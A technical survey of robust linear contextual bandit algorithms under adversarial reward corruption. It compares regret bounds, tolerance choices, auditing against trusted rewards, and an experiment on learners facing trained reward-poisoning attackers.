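After a phase of about m rounds, the design guarantees that xᵀV⁻¹x is at most 2d/m for every remaining action x, where V is now computed only from that phase's data. Changing one reward by c moves the estimated reward of x by c·xᵀV⁻¹xₛ, which is at most 2d|c|/m in size by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. A corruption total of C can therefore move any estimate by at most 2dC/m. With d = 10 and C = 100, this bound is 2 for a phase of 1,000 rounds, enough to make the estimates useless, and 0.02 for a phase of 100,000.

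The threshold allows for this shift, so the best action survives with high probability. For any other action that survives, corruption adds at most order dC/m to the bound on regret per round. The next phase has about 2m rounds, so this adds order dC to the regret bound in each phase, and there are at most log₂T phases.

Bogunovic and colleagues bound the shift more loosely and obtain regret of order

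√(dT log K) + d^(3/2) C log T.

Liu and colleagues removed the extra √d with a version that draws each action at random from the design instead of playing it a set number of times. Randomising also helps against a weak adversary, which must choose its changes before it knows the action. A change of 1 can move an estimate by up to d/m, but by at most √d/m on average over the actions in the design. Their corruption term against a weak adversary is therefore √d·C′, where C′ is the sum over rounds of the largest planned change.

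#### When C is unknown

Bogunovic and colleagues also have a version that does not need to know C. It replaces C in the threshold with a tolerance that starts high and, after an initial period, halves in every phase. As long as the tolerance is above C, the best action is safe. Once it falls below C, an adversary can get the best action dropped, but by then the phases are long. In a phase of m rounds, the adversary cannot eliminate the best action unless some other remaining action is within order C/m of it. The tolerance is set so that the rest of the run has at most order C·m rounds, and the total extra loss is therefore of order C². (These orders leave out factors of d.)

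The regret bound is the one above plus C². It applies only if C is at most

√T / (4d(log log d + 18) log T).

With ten features and ten million rounds, this limit is about 0.26, which is less than one false click. For larger C, the C² term needs a factor of d² log²T, about 26,000 in this example. Bogunovic and colleagues used much smaller constants in their experiments than in the theorem.

### Why this does not work when contexts change

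Phased elimination must be able to play a chosen list of vectors in chosen proportions. On a news site, every visitor brings a new set of action vectors, so the learner may never see the vectors it planned to play. Eliminating a vector also achieves nothing if that vector never comes back. CW-OFUL avoids the problem because the weight it gives each observation depends only on how uncertain the chosen action is, not on which actions are available later.

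Before CW-OFUL, Wei and colleagues proved an additive bound of order d^4.5·√T + d⁴C′ for changing action sets. With ten features, the factor on the corruption is 10,000, compared with 10 for CW-OFUL. Their algorithm is also too slow to use because it has to search a set defined by exponentially many constraints.

Methods for fixed actions become usable again if the contexts come from a fixed distribution. Each policy then has a fixed average action vector, so the learner can treat policies as its actions. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* credits Hanna and colleagues with using this reduction in 2023 to obtain regret of order d√T + d^(3/2)C′ without knowing C′, and extends the result to contexts that depend on earlier ones. Both results are for a weak adversary.

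Random variation in the contexts can also protect a very simple learner. Bogunovic and colleagues studied a greedy algorithm that has no exploration bonus and always picks the action with the highest estimate. They assume that the contexts vary enough for the chosen actions to add at least λ₀ of information per round, on average, in every direction. The smallest eigenvalue of V then grows in proportion to λ₀t, so corruption can move the estimate by at most order C/(λ₀t) in round t. Adding this up over all rounds gives C log T/λ₀, and the full regret is of order

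( √(dT) + C log T ) / λ₀,

ignoring logarithms in the first term. The learner does not need to know C. If the contexts hardly vary in some direction, however, λ₀ is close to zero and the bound is useless.

Corruption can have a large effect on a policy even when regret stays low. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits*, consider platforms that must treat sellers or creators fairly, meaning that one may be shown to a visitor with a higher probability than another only if its true expected reward for that visitor is higher. They prove that a corruption total C that hardly grows with T can make a fair algorithm break this rule persistently without changing the order of its regret. When two sellers are almost equally good, favouring one loses little reward but can deprive the other of most of its visitors. Their robust version for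 linear rewards stays fair with regret of order log²T + C, the best possible order for a fair algorithm.

### Corruption and a small bias in every round

If every round can have a bias of up to ε, CW-OFUL's bound is worse than the bound for an ellipsoid widened by ε√T, by the factor of √d noted earlier. He et al. left open whether CW-OFUL could match the best possible bounds for both problems.

Liu and colleagues closed this gap in 2024 for a fixed set of actions. Their randomised phased elimination algorithm has regret of order d√T plus the smaller of dC and √d·C′, if the operator sets the algorithm's threshold accordingly. The bound also covers misspecification, since C′ is at most εT when no bias exceeds ε.

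For changing action sets, combining two earlier arguments closes the gap if the operator knows both C and ε. Suppose the rewards contain corruption with a total of C and, on top of it, a bias of at most ε in every round. The corruption still adds at most ρC to the error of the weighted estimate. The regression argument for small changes also works with weights, and it limits the effect of the biases to √(Σ wₛε²), which is at most ε√T. A width of β + ρC + ε√T is therefore large enough. With ρ = √(L/T), the regret bound is

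R(T) ≤ 4(β + ε√T)√(TL) + 4CL,

which is of order d√T + √d·εT + dC, ignoring logarithms.

### Click probabilities

A linear model can predict click probabilities below 0 or above 1. *A Jointly Efficient and Near-Optimal Algorithm for Heteroskedastic Generalized Linear Bandits* (Kim, Lee and Yun, 2026) extends the weights of CW-OFUL to models in which the expected reward is an increasing function of x·θ*, such as the logistic function. It measures uncertainty with a matrix that counts an observation for more where this function is steep, because a reward there reveals more about θ*.

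Let s be the slope of the function at the best action and κ the inverse of its smallest slope over all possible parameters and actions. For clicks with the same s in every round, and ignoring logarithms, their regret bound is of order

d√(sT) + d²κ + d(1 + κ)C,

where the last term uses 1 in place of C if C is below 1. For a logistic model in which the best article always has a click probability of 0.05, s is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. This makes the first term only 0.22 times d√T. But κ is then at least 21, so the corruption term is at least 22 times dC. Kim and colleagues prove a lower bound of order dC, which leaves open whether the factor κ is necessary.

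### Noise with extreme values

CW-OFUL also assumes sub-Gaussian noise, in which extreme values are very rare. Purchase amounts, for example, may violate this assumption because a few customers spend far more than the rest. Treating these values as corruption would not help much, because they keep occurring and the corruption total C would therefore grow with T.

Tani and Futami (2026), in *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption*, credit Yu and colleagues (2025) with the first algorithm that handles both problems at once. That algorithm, GAdaOFUL, replaces squared error with a smooth version of the Huber loss. For a prediction error z and a threshold τ, the Huber loss is

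z²/2 if |z| ≤ τ, and τ|z| − τ²/2 otherwise.

Beyond the threshold, the loss grows linearly with slope τ. If τ is 3, an error of one million influences the estimate no more than an error of 3.

GAdaOFUL requires the noise in each round t to have a finite variance, at most νₜ². Ignoring logarithms, its regret is of order d√(Σ νₜ²) + dC for C of at least 1, or d√T + dC if the variances stay bounded. Unlike ridge regression, minimizing the Huber loss has no closed-form solution, so GAdaOFUL refits its model to all past data in every round. Round t takes computation of order t log T, which becomes a problem in long runs.

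#### A constant cost per round

Tani and Futami avoid refitting by using online mirror descent, which makes a single correction to the previous estimate after each reward:

θ̂ ← θ̂ − V⁻¹g,

where g is the gradient of the newest reward's loss. If the result is longer than S, the algorithm moves it to the nearest point within that limit, with distance measured by V. The whole update takes at most order d³ operations, however many rounds have passed.

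The algorithm divides each prediction error by a scale σ before applying the Huber loss. This scale is larger when the chosen action is uncertain, and the part of σ² that protects against corruption is C√(xᵀV⁻¹x) divided by about √d. For small errors, the loss is the squared error divided by 2σ², so rewards from uncertain actions get less weight, as in CW-OFUL. The Huber loss also limits the influence of rewards with large prediction errors.

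The noise may even have infinite variance. For some p above 1 and at most 2, the average of |η|ᵖ has to be finite, with a known limit. If this limit is the same in every round, the regret is of order

d·T^(1/p) + d·T^(1/p − 1/2)·C

for C of at least 1, ignoring logarithms. With p = 2, this is d√T + dC again. With p = 1.4, the first term grows like T^0.71, and C is multiplied by an extra factor of T^0.21, which is about 32 at ten million rounds. The same amount of corruption can therefore do more harm when the noise has heavier tails, at least according to the bound.

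The theorem's constants are so large that, with ten features and 5,000 rounds, the confidence width is more than 30,000 for noise with finite variance, although no expected reward exceeds 1. The theorem therefore shows how regret grows, but not how large it is in a run of this length.

#### The experiment

Tani and Futami compared their algorithm with GAdaOFUL on problems with ten features and 5,000 rounds, averaging over ten runs. The 20 actions offered in each round were random vectors of length 1, as was θ*. The adversary reversed the sign of the chosen action's expected reward in every round until it had used up its total, which was either 0 or 100. A total of 100 lasts at most a few hundred rounds, so all the corruption came early.

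With noise from a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, which has a variance of 3, the two algorithms had similar regret with and without corruption, but the new one was several orders of magnitude faster. With noise from a Pareto distribution that has infinite variance, GAdaOFUL's regret grew almost linearly even without corruption. The new algorithm's regret was higher with corruption than without it, but sublinear either way.

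The moment limit that Tani and Futami state for the Pareto noise matches a distribution with a mean of 3. If they did not subtract this mean, the rewards in that test were 3 too high on average, which violates the theorem's assumptions. They did not compare against LinUCB or CW-OFUL, so the results do not separate the benefit of the Huber loss from that of the weights.

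## Choosing a tolerance when the corruption total is unknown

The simplest approach when the corruption total C is unknown is to run CW-OFUL, the weighted version of LinUCB, with a guessed tolerance C̄ in place of C. He et al. prove that regret is then of order d√T + dC̄ as long as C is at most C̄. Because the bound depends on C̄ rather than C, a larger tolerance weakens the guarantee even if no rewards are corrupted.

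If C is above C̄, the only regret bound left is the trivial one of 2 per round. Plain LinUCB is the case C̄ = 0, and in the two-action example a single reward reported as −0.79 made it avoid the best action forever. The algorithm can still work when the tolerance is too low, because corruption can move the estimate by much less than the worst case.

### Why √T is the usual guess

Setting C̄ = √T adds regret of order d√T, the same order as the regret without corruption. The table shows several tolerances for ten features and 100,000 rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. The second column gives the share of rounds that an adversary could corrupt by 1 each without exceeding the tolerance.

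| Tolerance C̄ | Share of rounds | d√T + dC̄ | Regret per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 3,200 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.1% | 4,200 | 0.04 |
| 316 (√T) | 0.3% | 6,300 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 13,200 | 0.13 |
| 5,600 (T^(3/4)) | 5.6% | 59,000 | 0.59 |

Raising the tolerance from zero to 316 doubles the clean regret, and raising it from zero to 5,600 multiplies the regret by almost 19. Lowering a tolerance that is already below √T saves little regret.

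Because of the constants, setting a tolerance raises the regret bound by more than the orders suggest. For ten million rounds and the earlier settings (R = S = λ = 1 and δ = 0.01), the full bound is 1.4 million for plain LinUCB on clean rewards and about 6.3 million for a tolerance of √T. For a tolerance of T^(3/4), the bound is vacuous until about a trillion rounds.

### No algorithm can tolerate much more for the same clean regret

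He et al. also prove a lower bound. If an algorithm's expected regret on clean rewards is at most R_T on every problem, then its expected regret is linear in T on some problem with a corruption total of order R_T/d.

The proof uses d actions with unrelated parameters and no noise. The first action earns 1/4 and the others earn 1/8. Choosing any other action adds 1/8 to the regret, so the algorithm does this at most 8R_T times on average. Since there are d − 1 worse actions, the average for at least one of them is at most 8R_T/(d − 1). By Markov's inequality, the algorithm chooses that action fewer than 16R_T/(d − 1) times in at least half of runs.

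Suppose instead that this rarely chosen action has a true reward of 3/8, the highest of any action, but an adversary reports 1/8 whenever the algorithm chooses it. The algorithm observes the same rewards as before, so in at least half of runs it again chooses the action fewer than 16R_T/(d − 1) times. Each of these choices adds 1/4 to the corruption total, which is therefore at most 4R_T/(d − 1) in those runs. The algorithm loses at least 1/8 in each round where it chooses a different action.

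With ten features, 100,000 rounds and R_T = d√T = 3,162, a corruption total of about 1,400 is enough to push regret above 11,700 in at least half of runs. Never choosing the best action would give a regret of at least 12,500. CW-OFUL's tolerance of 316 is lower than 1,400 only by a constant factor.

Bogunovic and colleagues had proved a version of this result for two actions. They concluded that when C is unknown, an algorithm with clean regret of order √T must have a corruption term that grows at least like C², apart from logarithms, so the term cannot be linear in C. They suggested that an algorithm might tolerate more corruption if the operator accepted higher clean regret, and left this for future work.

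CW-OFUL's one setting, C̄, controls this trade-off. For any acceptable clean regret R_T between d√T and T, the operator sets C̄ = R_T/d, and the algorithm then withstands corruption up to that amount. By the lower bound, no algorithm with the same clean regret can withstand more than a constant or logarithmic factor times that amount. In the table, an operator who wants to withstand corruption of 5,600 instead of 316 has to accept clean regret of order 56,000 instead of 3,200.

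A bound of order √T + C² sounds as if performance declines gradually as C grows, but Liu and colleagues show how little it takes to obtain one. Set C̄ = √T. If C is at most √T, regret is of order √T. If C is larger, C² exceeds T, so the bound holds however badly the algorithm does. (These orders leave out factors of d.)

### Why LinUCB is cheap to attack although √T is tolerable

Garcelon and colleagues showed that an attacker can make plain LinUCB choose a target action in almost every round, using a total change to the rewards that grows only logarithmically with T. CW-OFUL withstands any attack that changes the rewards by a total of up to √T. These results are compatible because they concern different algorithms, and the lower-bound argument explains the difference.

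That argument applies to the clean regret on a single problem as well as to the worst case. When one action is clearly best, LinUCB's regret grows only like log²T, so it rarely tries the other actions. An adversary can hide a good action using total corruption proportional to the number of times LinUCB tries it. An algorithm that withstands a corruption total of √T has to try every action much more often, even on easy problems.

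In a noiseless example with ten unrelated actions and ten million rounds, the first action gives a reward of 0.4 and the others give 0. With the theoretical width, LinUCB chooses each of the other nine about 1,060 times. CW-OFUL with C̄ = √T chooses each about 63,000 times, because it gives little weight to rewards from actions it has not explored well. The clean regret is about 3,800 for LinUCB and 228,000 for CW-OFUL.

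Suppose the second action really earns 0.8, but an adversary reports 0 each time it is chosen. The adversary can hide the action's value from LinUCB for the whole run by changing rewards by a total of about 850, which causes about 4 million in regret. The same strategy would need a total of about 50,000 against CW-OFUL.

A tolerance of √T therefore preserves the order of the worst-case regret bound, but on a problem with a clear gap it can raise regret from order log²T to as much as order d√T. The gap-dependent bound for CW-OFUL, d²/Δ + dC̄, also includes a d√T term when C̄ = √T.

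The results also rest on different assumptions. Garcelon and colleagues' attack requires separate parameters for each action and a target whose expected reward stays above some positive value for every visitor. It also requires a version of LinUCB that makes no allowance for corruption and an attack budget that grows with T. The guarantee for CW-OFUL holds for any contexts, even if the adversary sees each action before corrupting the reward, but only when the total corruption is at most C̄.

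Larger attacks can still steer CW-OFUL, because its regret is sublinear and the general poisoning argument therefore applies. When each action has its own parameter, an attacker can steer it toward a target action with total corruption of order d√T/Δ, where Δ is the margin by which the target leads on the altered rewards. This exceeds the R_T/d of the lower bound, partly because the attacker must lower the rewards of every other action to promote a target, whereas the attack in the lower bound only has to hide the action that the algorithm tries least.

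### Drawing a tolerance at random

Other methods are designed to adapt to C during the run. The lower bound also applies to them when the adversary sees each action, so they must either tolerate less corruption or rely on stronger assumptions.

Zhao and colleagues run about log₂(2T) levels in parallel, where T is the number of rounds. For 100,000 rounds, that is 18 levels. Level ℓ is meant for a corruption total of up to about 2^ℓ. In each round, the algorithm draws level ℓ with probability 2^(−ℓ), and the first level gets the remaining probability. A level for large totals therefore learns from few rounds, and its data should contain only a small part of the corruption.

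At each level, the algorithm intersects two confidence sets, one built from all the data and one from that level's data. If they do not overlap, it uses the set from the next level up. It then picks an action that would be best for some parameter in the resulting set.

The regret guarantee assumes that the adversary commits to its changes before seeing the action and that the learner knows a bound on the variance of each reward's noise. If the noise variance stays bounded, the regret bound is of order C′²d√T, where C′ is the sum of the largest planned change in each round. This bound is sublinear only if C′ grows more slowly than T^(1/4). With ten features and 100,000 rounds, it exceeds the largest possible regret of 200,000 once C′ is above about 8, even ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

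### Letting a second bandit choose the width

RobustBandit, by Ding and colleagues, treats choosing the tolerance as another bandit problem. At the start of each epoch, EXP3, a bandit algorithm for adversarial rewards, picks a tolerance from 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on. LinUCB then restarts with its confidence ellipsoid widened for that tolerance. At the end of the epoch, EXP3 updates its selection probabilities using the total reward collected. Restarting LinUCB discards any corrupted rewards it received in earlier epochs.

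The adversary may see each action before it alters the reward. The method also covers an adversary who alters the feature vectors instead, which none of the other guarantees here do. With epochs of about d√T rounds, the stated regret is of order

√d(C + 1)T^(3/4) + d^(3/2)·C·T^(1/4).

With ten features and 100,000 rounds, there are only 32 epochs in which to choose among about 19 tolerances. The clean regret in the bound is about 17,800. With that much regret, CW-OFUL could have a tolerance of about 1,800. The bound for RobustBandit, by contrast, exceeds 200,000 at C = 10.

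Zhao and colleagues argue that the proof is flawed because it uses a bound for LinUCB with a suitable tolerance in every epoch, which may not bound the corresponding quantity when EXP3 keeps changing the tolerance. They were responding to a 2021 version of the paper, but the proof published in 2022 still divides the regret in the same way. Ding and colleagues also propose a version of the algorithm that never restarts, which did better in their tests but has no guarantee.

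### Comparing learners with different tolerances

Wei and colleagues use model selection, which means running several learners with different assumptions and dropping those that the data contradict. Their algorithm COBE works like this:

1. Start one learner for each tolerance from about √T up to T, doubling each time.
2. In each round, draw one learner at random, let it choose the action, and give the reward to that learner only. The learner with the lowest tolerance gets about half of the rounds, the next one a quarter, then an eighth, and so on.
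3. Estimate what each learner would have earned alone by dividing its total reward by its probability.
4. If a learner has earned so much less than one with a higher tolerance that its own regret guarantee must have failed, drop the learner with the lowest tolerance and restart the rest.

For 100,000 rounds, the tolerances could be 512, 1,024, 2,048 and so on. The second learner acts in a quarter of the rounds, so it should receive about a quarter of the corruption and needs an allowance of 1,024/4 = 256. The third acts in an eighth of the rounds and needs 2,048/8 = 256. Every learner has about the same allowance, apart from a margin for chance, and running all of them increases regret by only a logarithmic factor compared with running one.

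With CW-OFUL as the learner, COBE has regret of order d√T + dC′ without knowing C′, as He and colleagues point out. Unlike with a fixed tolerance, the added regret depends only on the corruption that the adversary actually planned. For a fixed set of actions, Liu and colleagues use COBE with their randomised elimination algorithm to reduce the corruption term to √d·C′.

#### Why this does not contradict the lower bound

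In the lower bound, the adversary sees each action and changes the reward only when the algorithm chooses the action the adversary wants to hide. In COBE's setting, the adversary has to plan its changes before the algorithm draws a learner, and C′ counts every planned change. If a learner acts in one round out of 16, hiding an action from it 100 times takes about 1,600 rounds of planned changes. An adversary who sees the action first could wait until that learner acts and change the reward only 100 times.

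The randomness is essential. CW-OFUL on its own is deterministic, so an adversary can keep C′ equal to C, and the lower bound applies.

Whether COBE helps therefore depends on how the corruption arises. A sensor that fails for an hour adds the same error whatever the learner chooses, so C and C′ are equal. A bot that clicks on article B whenever B appears adds to C only when the learner shows B, but it adds to C′ in every round. If the learner shows B 100 times in 100,000 rounds, C′ is 100,000, which makes COBE's bound vacuous, while C is 100, well within CW-OFUL's tolerance of 316.

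#### Recovering low regret on easy problems

COBE starts from a tolerance of about √T, so it too gives up logarithmic regret when one action is clearly best. For a fixed set of actions, Wei and colleagues have a second algorithm, G-COBE, that avoids this loss. Its candidate for the best action is the one that the learner with the lowest tolerance chose most often. G-COBE then mostly plays the candidate, while a robust learner restricted to the other actions keeps testing whether one of them is better. If the measured gap between the candidate and the other actions becomes too small, the algorithm looks for a new candidate with a higher tolerance.

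Up to factors of d and logarithms, the algorithm's regret is of order min(√T, 1/Δ) + C′. The lower bound would rule this out for an adversary who sees each action, because that adversary could hide the best action with total corruption that hardly grows with T.

### When contexts are random

When visitors arrive at random from a fixed distribution, the learner can treat policies as a fixed set of actions. Hanna, Yang and Fragouli (2022), in *Contexts can be Cheap*, define one action for each possible parameter θ. Its vector g(θ) is the average, over visitors, of the action vector that would be best if θ were the true parameter. To play g(θ), the learner shows the current visitor the action that is best under θ. The expected reward is g(θ)·θ*, so the new problem is also linear, with the same true parameter θ*.

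For example, suppose half of the visitors can be shown (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8), and the other half (0, 1) or (0.8, 0.6). With θ = (1, 0), the learner shows (1, 0) to the first group and (0.8, 0.6) to the second, so g(θ) = (0.9, 0.3). If θ* = (0.5, 0.6), the average reward is 0.63. With θ = θ*, the learner shows (0.6, 0.8) to the first group and (0.8, 0.6) to the second, so g(θ) = (0.7, 0.7) and the average reward is 0.77.

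When the learner does not know the distribution, it estimates g from the visitors in the previous batch of rounds. Errors in this estimate act like a small misspecification that shrinks as batches get longer. Hanna and colleagues note that any better algorithm for fixed actions would also improve their regret bound of d√T + d^(3/2)·C′. Liu and colleagues' later result should therefore reduce the corruption term to √d·C′ for random contexts. They list the best dependence on C′ as an open problem for contexts that an adversary can choose.

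*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) also assumes random contexts but allows nonlinear rewards. Its method refits a regression only about log T times in the whole run, and the analysis extends to corrupted rewards.

### Greedy choice when contexts vary enough

When contexts have variation λ₀, the greedy algorithm that Bogunovic and colleagues studied needs no tolerance and has regret of order (√(dT) + C)/λ₀, even if the adversary sees each action. The lower bound does not apply because it relies on d actions that never change. With varying contexts, every choice gives information about every direction of θ*, so an adversary cannot hide an action's value by corrupting only the few rounds in which the algorithm chooses it.

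The condition on the contexts is strict. The greedy algorithm picks vectors that score highly under its estimate, so the contexts must vary in every direction even among vectors that score highly for some parameter. Ding and colleagues object that this rarely holds, because the vectors a bandit algorithm selects are a very biased sample. The condition always fails when each article has its own parameter, because an article's stacked vector is zero in the positions of all other articles.

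If action vectors have length at most 1, λ₀ cannot exceed 1/d. The bound is therefore at least of order d^(3/2)√T + dC, which is worse than CW-OFUL's bound when rewards are clean.

### Which method to use

An operator's choice between CW-OFUL with a fixed tolerance and COBE depends mainly on whether the corruption can vary with the action the learner has just chosen. False clicks and fake reviews usually do, which favours CW-OFUL. Faults that affect all actions alike favour COBE.

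The last two columns of the table give the order of regret, without constants or logarithms, for ten features and 100,000 rounds when C and C′ are both 100 or both 1,000. The values for the greedy algorithm use the largest possible λ₀, which is 0.1.

| Method | Conditions | Order of regret | Total of 100 | Total of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CW-OFUL, C̄ = √T | C at most √T | d√T | 6,300 | no guarantee |
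| CW-OFUL, C̄ = T^(3/4) | C at most T^(3/4) | d·T^(3/4) | 59,000 | 59,000 |
| Multi-level sets | Adversary commits first, known noise variances | C′²d√T | vacuous | vacuous |
| RobustBandit | Disputed proof | √d(C + 1)T^(3/4) + d^(3/2)·C·T^(1/4) | vacuous | vacuous |
| COBE with CW-OFUL | Adversary commits first | d√T + dC′ | 4,200 | 13,200 |
| Reduction to fixed actions | Adversary commits first, random contexts | d√T + d^(3/2)·C′ | 6,300 | 35,000 |
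| Greedy | Contexts vary in every direction | (√(dT) + C)/λ₀ | 11,000 | 20,000 |

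## Checking for corrupted rewards and comparing algorithms in experiments

Choosing a tolerance would be easier if the operator could measure the corruption. The recorded rewards alone can reveal some kinds of corruption, because false rewards may not fit a linear model or may change over time. They cannot reveal a stable bias that is linear in the features, as the earlier proof showed, so the operator needs rewards from a trusted source to detect it.

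### Testing whether rewards are linear

Ghosh and colleagues predict one action's reward from the rewards of d other actions. They switch to UCB if the confidence interval for this prediction does not overlap with the one computed from the action's own rewards.

Suppose the running example has a third action, D = (0, 1), with a true reward of 0.6, and someone raises A's reward from 0.5 to 0.9. The rewards of A and D then fit the parameter (0.9, 0.6), which predicts a reward of 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 1.02 for B. B's recorded rewards average 0.78, which is 0.24 lower. With 100 observations per action and noise with standard deviation 0.5, the standard error of this gap is about 0.07, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

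The gap does not show which rewards are false, and the residuals (recorded rewards minus fitted ones) can be furthest from zero for an action whose rewards are true. Suppose only A's rewards are false, and LinUCB has chosen A 10,000 times, B 400 times and D 100 times. The fit follows A's rewards closely because there are so many of them, so the average residual is about 0.002 for A, −0.07 for B and 0.21 for D.

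If the bias is linear, there is no gap. The earlier bias vector (0.4, −0.4) changes the three rewards to 0.90, 0.70 and 0.20, and the prediction for B from the other two is exactly 0.70. A single test at the start also misses any corruption that begins later, and it is likely to miss false rewards for a single action. With 500 actions and 50 features, as in Ghosh and colleagues' Yahoo! experiment, the test has only about a 10% chance of sampling that action. Small deviations take many samples to detect, because the number required per action grows roughly as the inverse square of the deviation.

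On a news site, where the same feature vector rarely repeats, the operator can average residuals over groups of similar visitors instead. If the model predicts a click rate of 0.05 for young visitors in the evening and the logged rate is 0.09, either the model lacks a feature or something is wrong with the clicks. Switching to UCB helps only if the model lacks a feature. If the clicks are false, UCB learns from them too, and in the example it would settle on A.

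### Comparing old and new rewards

An operator with older data on each action can compare the action's past and current average rewards, as Garcelon and colleagues suggest. If bots raise an article's click rate from 0.05 to 0.08, the difference reaches three standard errors after about 1,200 views in each period. With that threshold, checking 20 articles every day for a month, or 600 comparisons, would still produce one or two false alarms by chance.

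Averages can also change because LinUCB is learning. If it first shows the sports story from the replay example to everyone and later mostly to fans, the story's click rate rises from 0.06 to 0.092 without any corruption. The comparison should therefore be between similar visitors. Even then, the click rate may fall without corruption because the story has become less interesting.

Corruption that is present from the start and stays constant causes no drift. Garcelon and colleagues note that this makes one of their attacks hard to detect. The attack gives every action except the target an average reward of zero, which is plausible in advertising but would look suspicious in some other applications. Their adaptive attack is easier to detect because the amount by which it changes rewards varies over time.

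There may also be no new data to compare with the old. Zeng and colleagues' attacker adds fake records before launch that make UCB avoid every action except the target. UCB then never collects the new rewards that would show that the old averages for the avoided actions are false.

### Auditing against trusted rewards

In an audit, the operator picks rounds at random and determines the reward of each by a more reliable method, such as checking whether a click came from a person. The recorded reward minus the trusted one is the corruption in that round. If both rewards lie between 0 and 1, this difference lies between −1 and 1, and for the average of n differences Hoeffding's inequality gives

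P( |average − true mean| ≥ a ) ≤ 2 exp(−na²/2).

Estimating the mean bias to within a = 0.05 with 95% confidence requires the right-hand side to be at most 0.05. This takes n = 2 ln(40)/0.05², or about 2,950 audits. A margin of 0.01 takes about 73,800 audits.

Fewer audits are often enough, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the largest possible variance and most differences are zero. If 3% of rounds contain a false click, the standard deviation of the differences is about 0.17. By the normal approximation, about 1,120 audits are then enough to estimate the mean to within 0.01. The operator should choose which rounds to audit only after recording their rewards, since an attacker who knew the sample in advance could avoid corrupting those rounds.

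The mean bias can be zero when false rewards cancel out, but the average absolute difference, multiplied by T, estimates the corruption total C. If C is above √T ≈ 316 over 100,000 rounds and no single change exceeds 1, more than 0.3% of the rounds are corrupted, and a random audit of 950 rounds has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If the audit finds no differences, that is good evidence that a tolerance of √T is high enough. For ten million rounds, the same check requires auditing about 9,500 rounds.

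### Why the audit must include rarely chosen actions

A random sample of rounds contains mostly the actions that the policy already prefers. In the poisoning example, the policy chose B in only 12 of 100,000 rounds, and the attacker altered only those 12 rewards. An audit of 2,950 random rounds has about a 70% chance of missing all 12. The average bias over the whole log is less than 0.0001, yet the policy lost about 28,000 in true reward.

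The operator should therefore set a target number of audits for each action and have the system play rarely chosen actions at random times to reach it. In the example, a few audits of B would expose the attack. If the attacker responds by not corrupting those rounds, LinUCB receives the accurate rewards for B that it lacked. Each extra play of an action that really is worse adds to the regret.

With many actions, this takes many more audits. Estimating the bias of each of 20 actions to within 0.05, with 95% confidence for all of them together, takes about 5,350 audits per action, or 107,000 in total. If the actions share a parameter with six features and the bias is linear, about 32,000 are enough. The operator would spread them over the actions according to an optimal design, as in phased elimination, and fit a linear model to the differences. This smaller audit can miss a bias that affects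 only one action.

### Learning from trusted rewards

A learner can also learn from trusted rewards instead of recorded ones. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2021) studies bandits without features in which the learner may request the true reward of its chosen action in any round. The simplest algorithm in the paper, Secure-ETC, plays all actions with verified rewards until one is clearly best, then chooses that one for the rest of the run. It ignores later rewards, so an attacker gains nothing by changing them. The expected number of verified rewards and the regret are both of order log T, however large the corruption is. Rangi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can restore regret of that order with fewer than order log T verifications.

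The number of verified rewards needed also depends on the gap Δ between the actions. With two actions and a known gap, verifying ln T/Δ² rewards per action reduces the probability of committing to the wrong action to at most 1/T. For T = 100,000 rounds, that is about 150 rewards per action if the gap is 0.28. If the gap is 0.01, which is common with click rates, it is 115,000 per action, so the run would end before exploration does. Rangi and colleagues offer a second algorithm, Secure-UCB, to avoid this problem.

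If the operator can verify only n rewards and n grows more slowly than T, no algorithm can fully recover from unlimited corruption. With n verified rewards, a learner cannot reliably distinguish two actions whose rewards differ by less than about 1/√n, and choosing the worse one in every round can add about T/√n to the regret. A third algorithm, Secure-BARBAR, has regret of order min(C, T/√n), up to logarithmic factors, against an adversary that commits to its changes before seeing the action. For 100,000 rounds and 2,950 verified rewards, T/√n is about 1,800.

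### LinUCB and its robust version under learned attacks

*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović, 2026) compares LinUCB with two learners based on transformers, the type of neural network behind language models. The first, DPT, trains on many simulated problems to predict the best action from a record of past rounds. The second, AT-DPT, adds training against attackers that alter the rewards.

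The linear problems had ten actions and two features. In a random 10%, 20% or 40% of rounds, an attacker added to the reward an amount that depended only on the action. Each attacker had learned its ten amounts by trial and error to minimise the true reward of one particular algorithm, with a penalty if the vector of amounts had a length above 3.

The comparison also included Ding and colleagues' robust LinUCB, which widens the ellipsoid for a given tolerance C̄. Setting C̄ to the upper limit on the corruption, as their theorem suggests, gives 1.2T when the attacker alters 40% of rewards. Sasnauskas and colleagues found that this worked poorly, so they also tried 1.2 and a value of the same order as their geometric mean, 1.2√T. The table shows regret measured in true rewards, averaged over ten repetitions, with attacks in 40% of rounds. The last column gives the highest regret that any of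 the six trained attackers caused.

| Algorithm | Clean rewards | Random attack | Attacker trained on this algorithm | Worst attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinUCB | 3.5 | 5.2 | 35.2 | 49.4 |
| Robust LinUCB, C̄ = 1.2T | 110.9 | 109.5 | 107.8 | 108.1 |
| Robust LinUCB, C̄ of order √T | 34.1 | 28.3 | 51.4 | 54.5 |
| Robust LinUCB, C̄ = 1.2 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 35.4 | 46.2 |
| DPT | 3.4 | 6.6 | 71.4 | 73.5 |
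| AT-DPT | 3.9 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 2.9 |

With the largest tolerance, regret is about 110 whether or not anyone attacks. The exploration bonuses are probably so large that the choices hardly depend on the rewards. With a tolerance of 1.2, the robust version performs about as well as plain LinUCB, with differences within the margin of error. This is unsurprising, because 1.2 is about how much the attacker could change the reward in a single round on average, so the algorithm is almost plain LinUCB.

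These results are consistent with the theory. The attacks change rewards by a total proportional to T, and no guarantee for LinUCB or its robust versions gives sublinear regret at that level. But the results show that a tolerance of order √T can worsen performance in a short run. It raised regret on clean data about tenfold, and regret under attack was also higher than LinUCB's.

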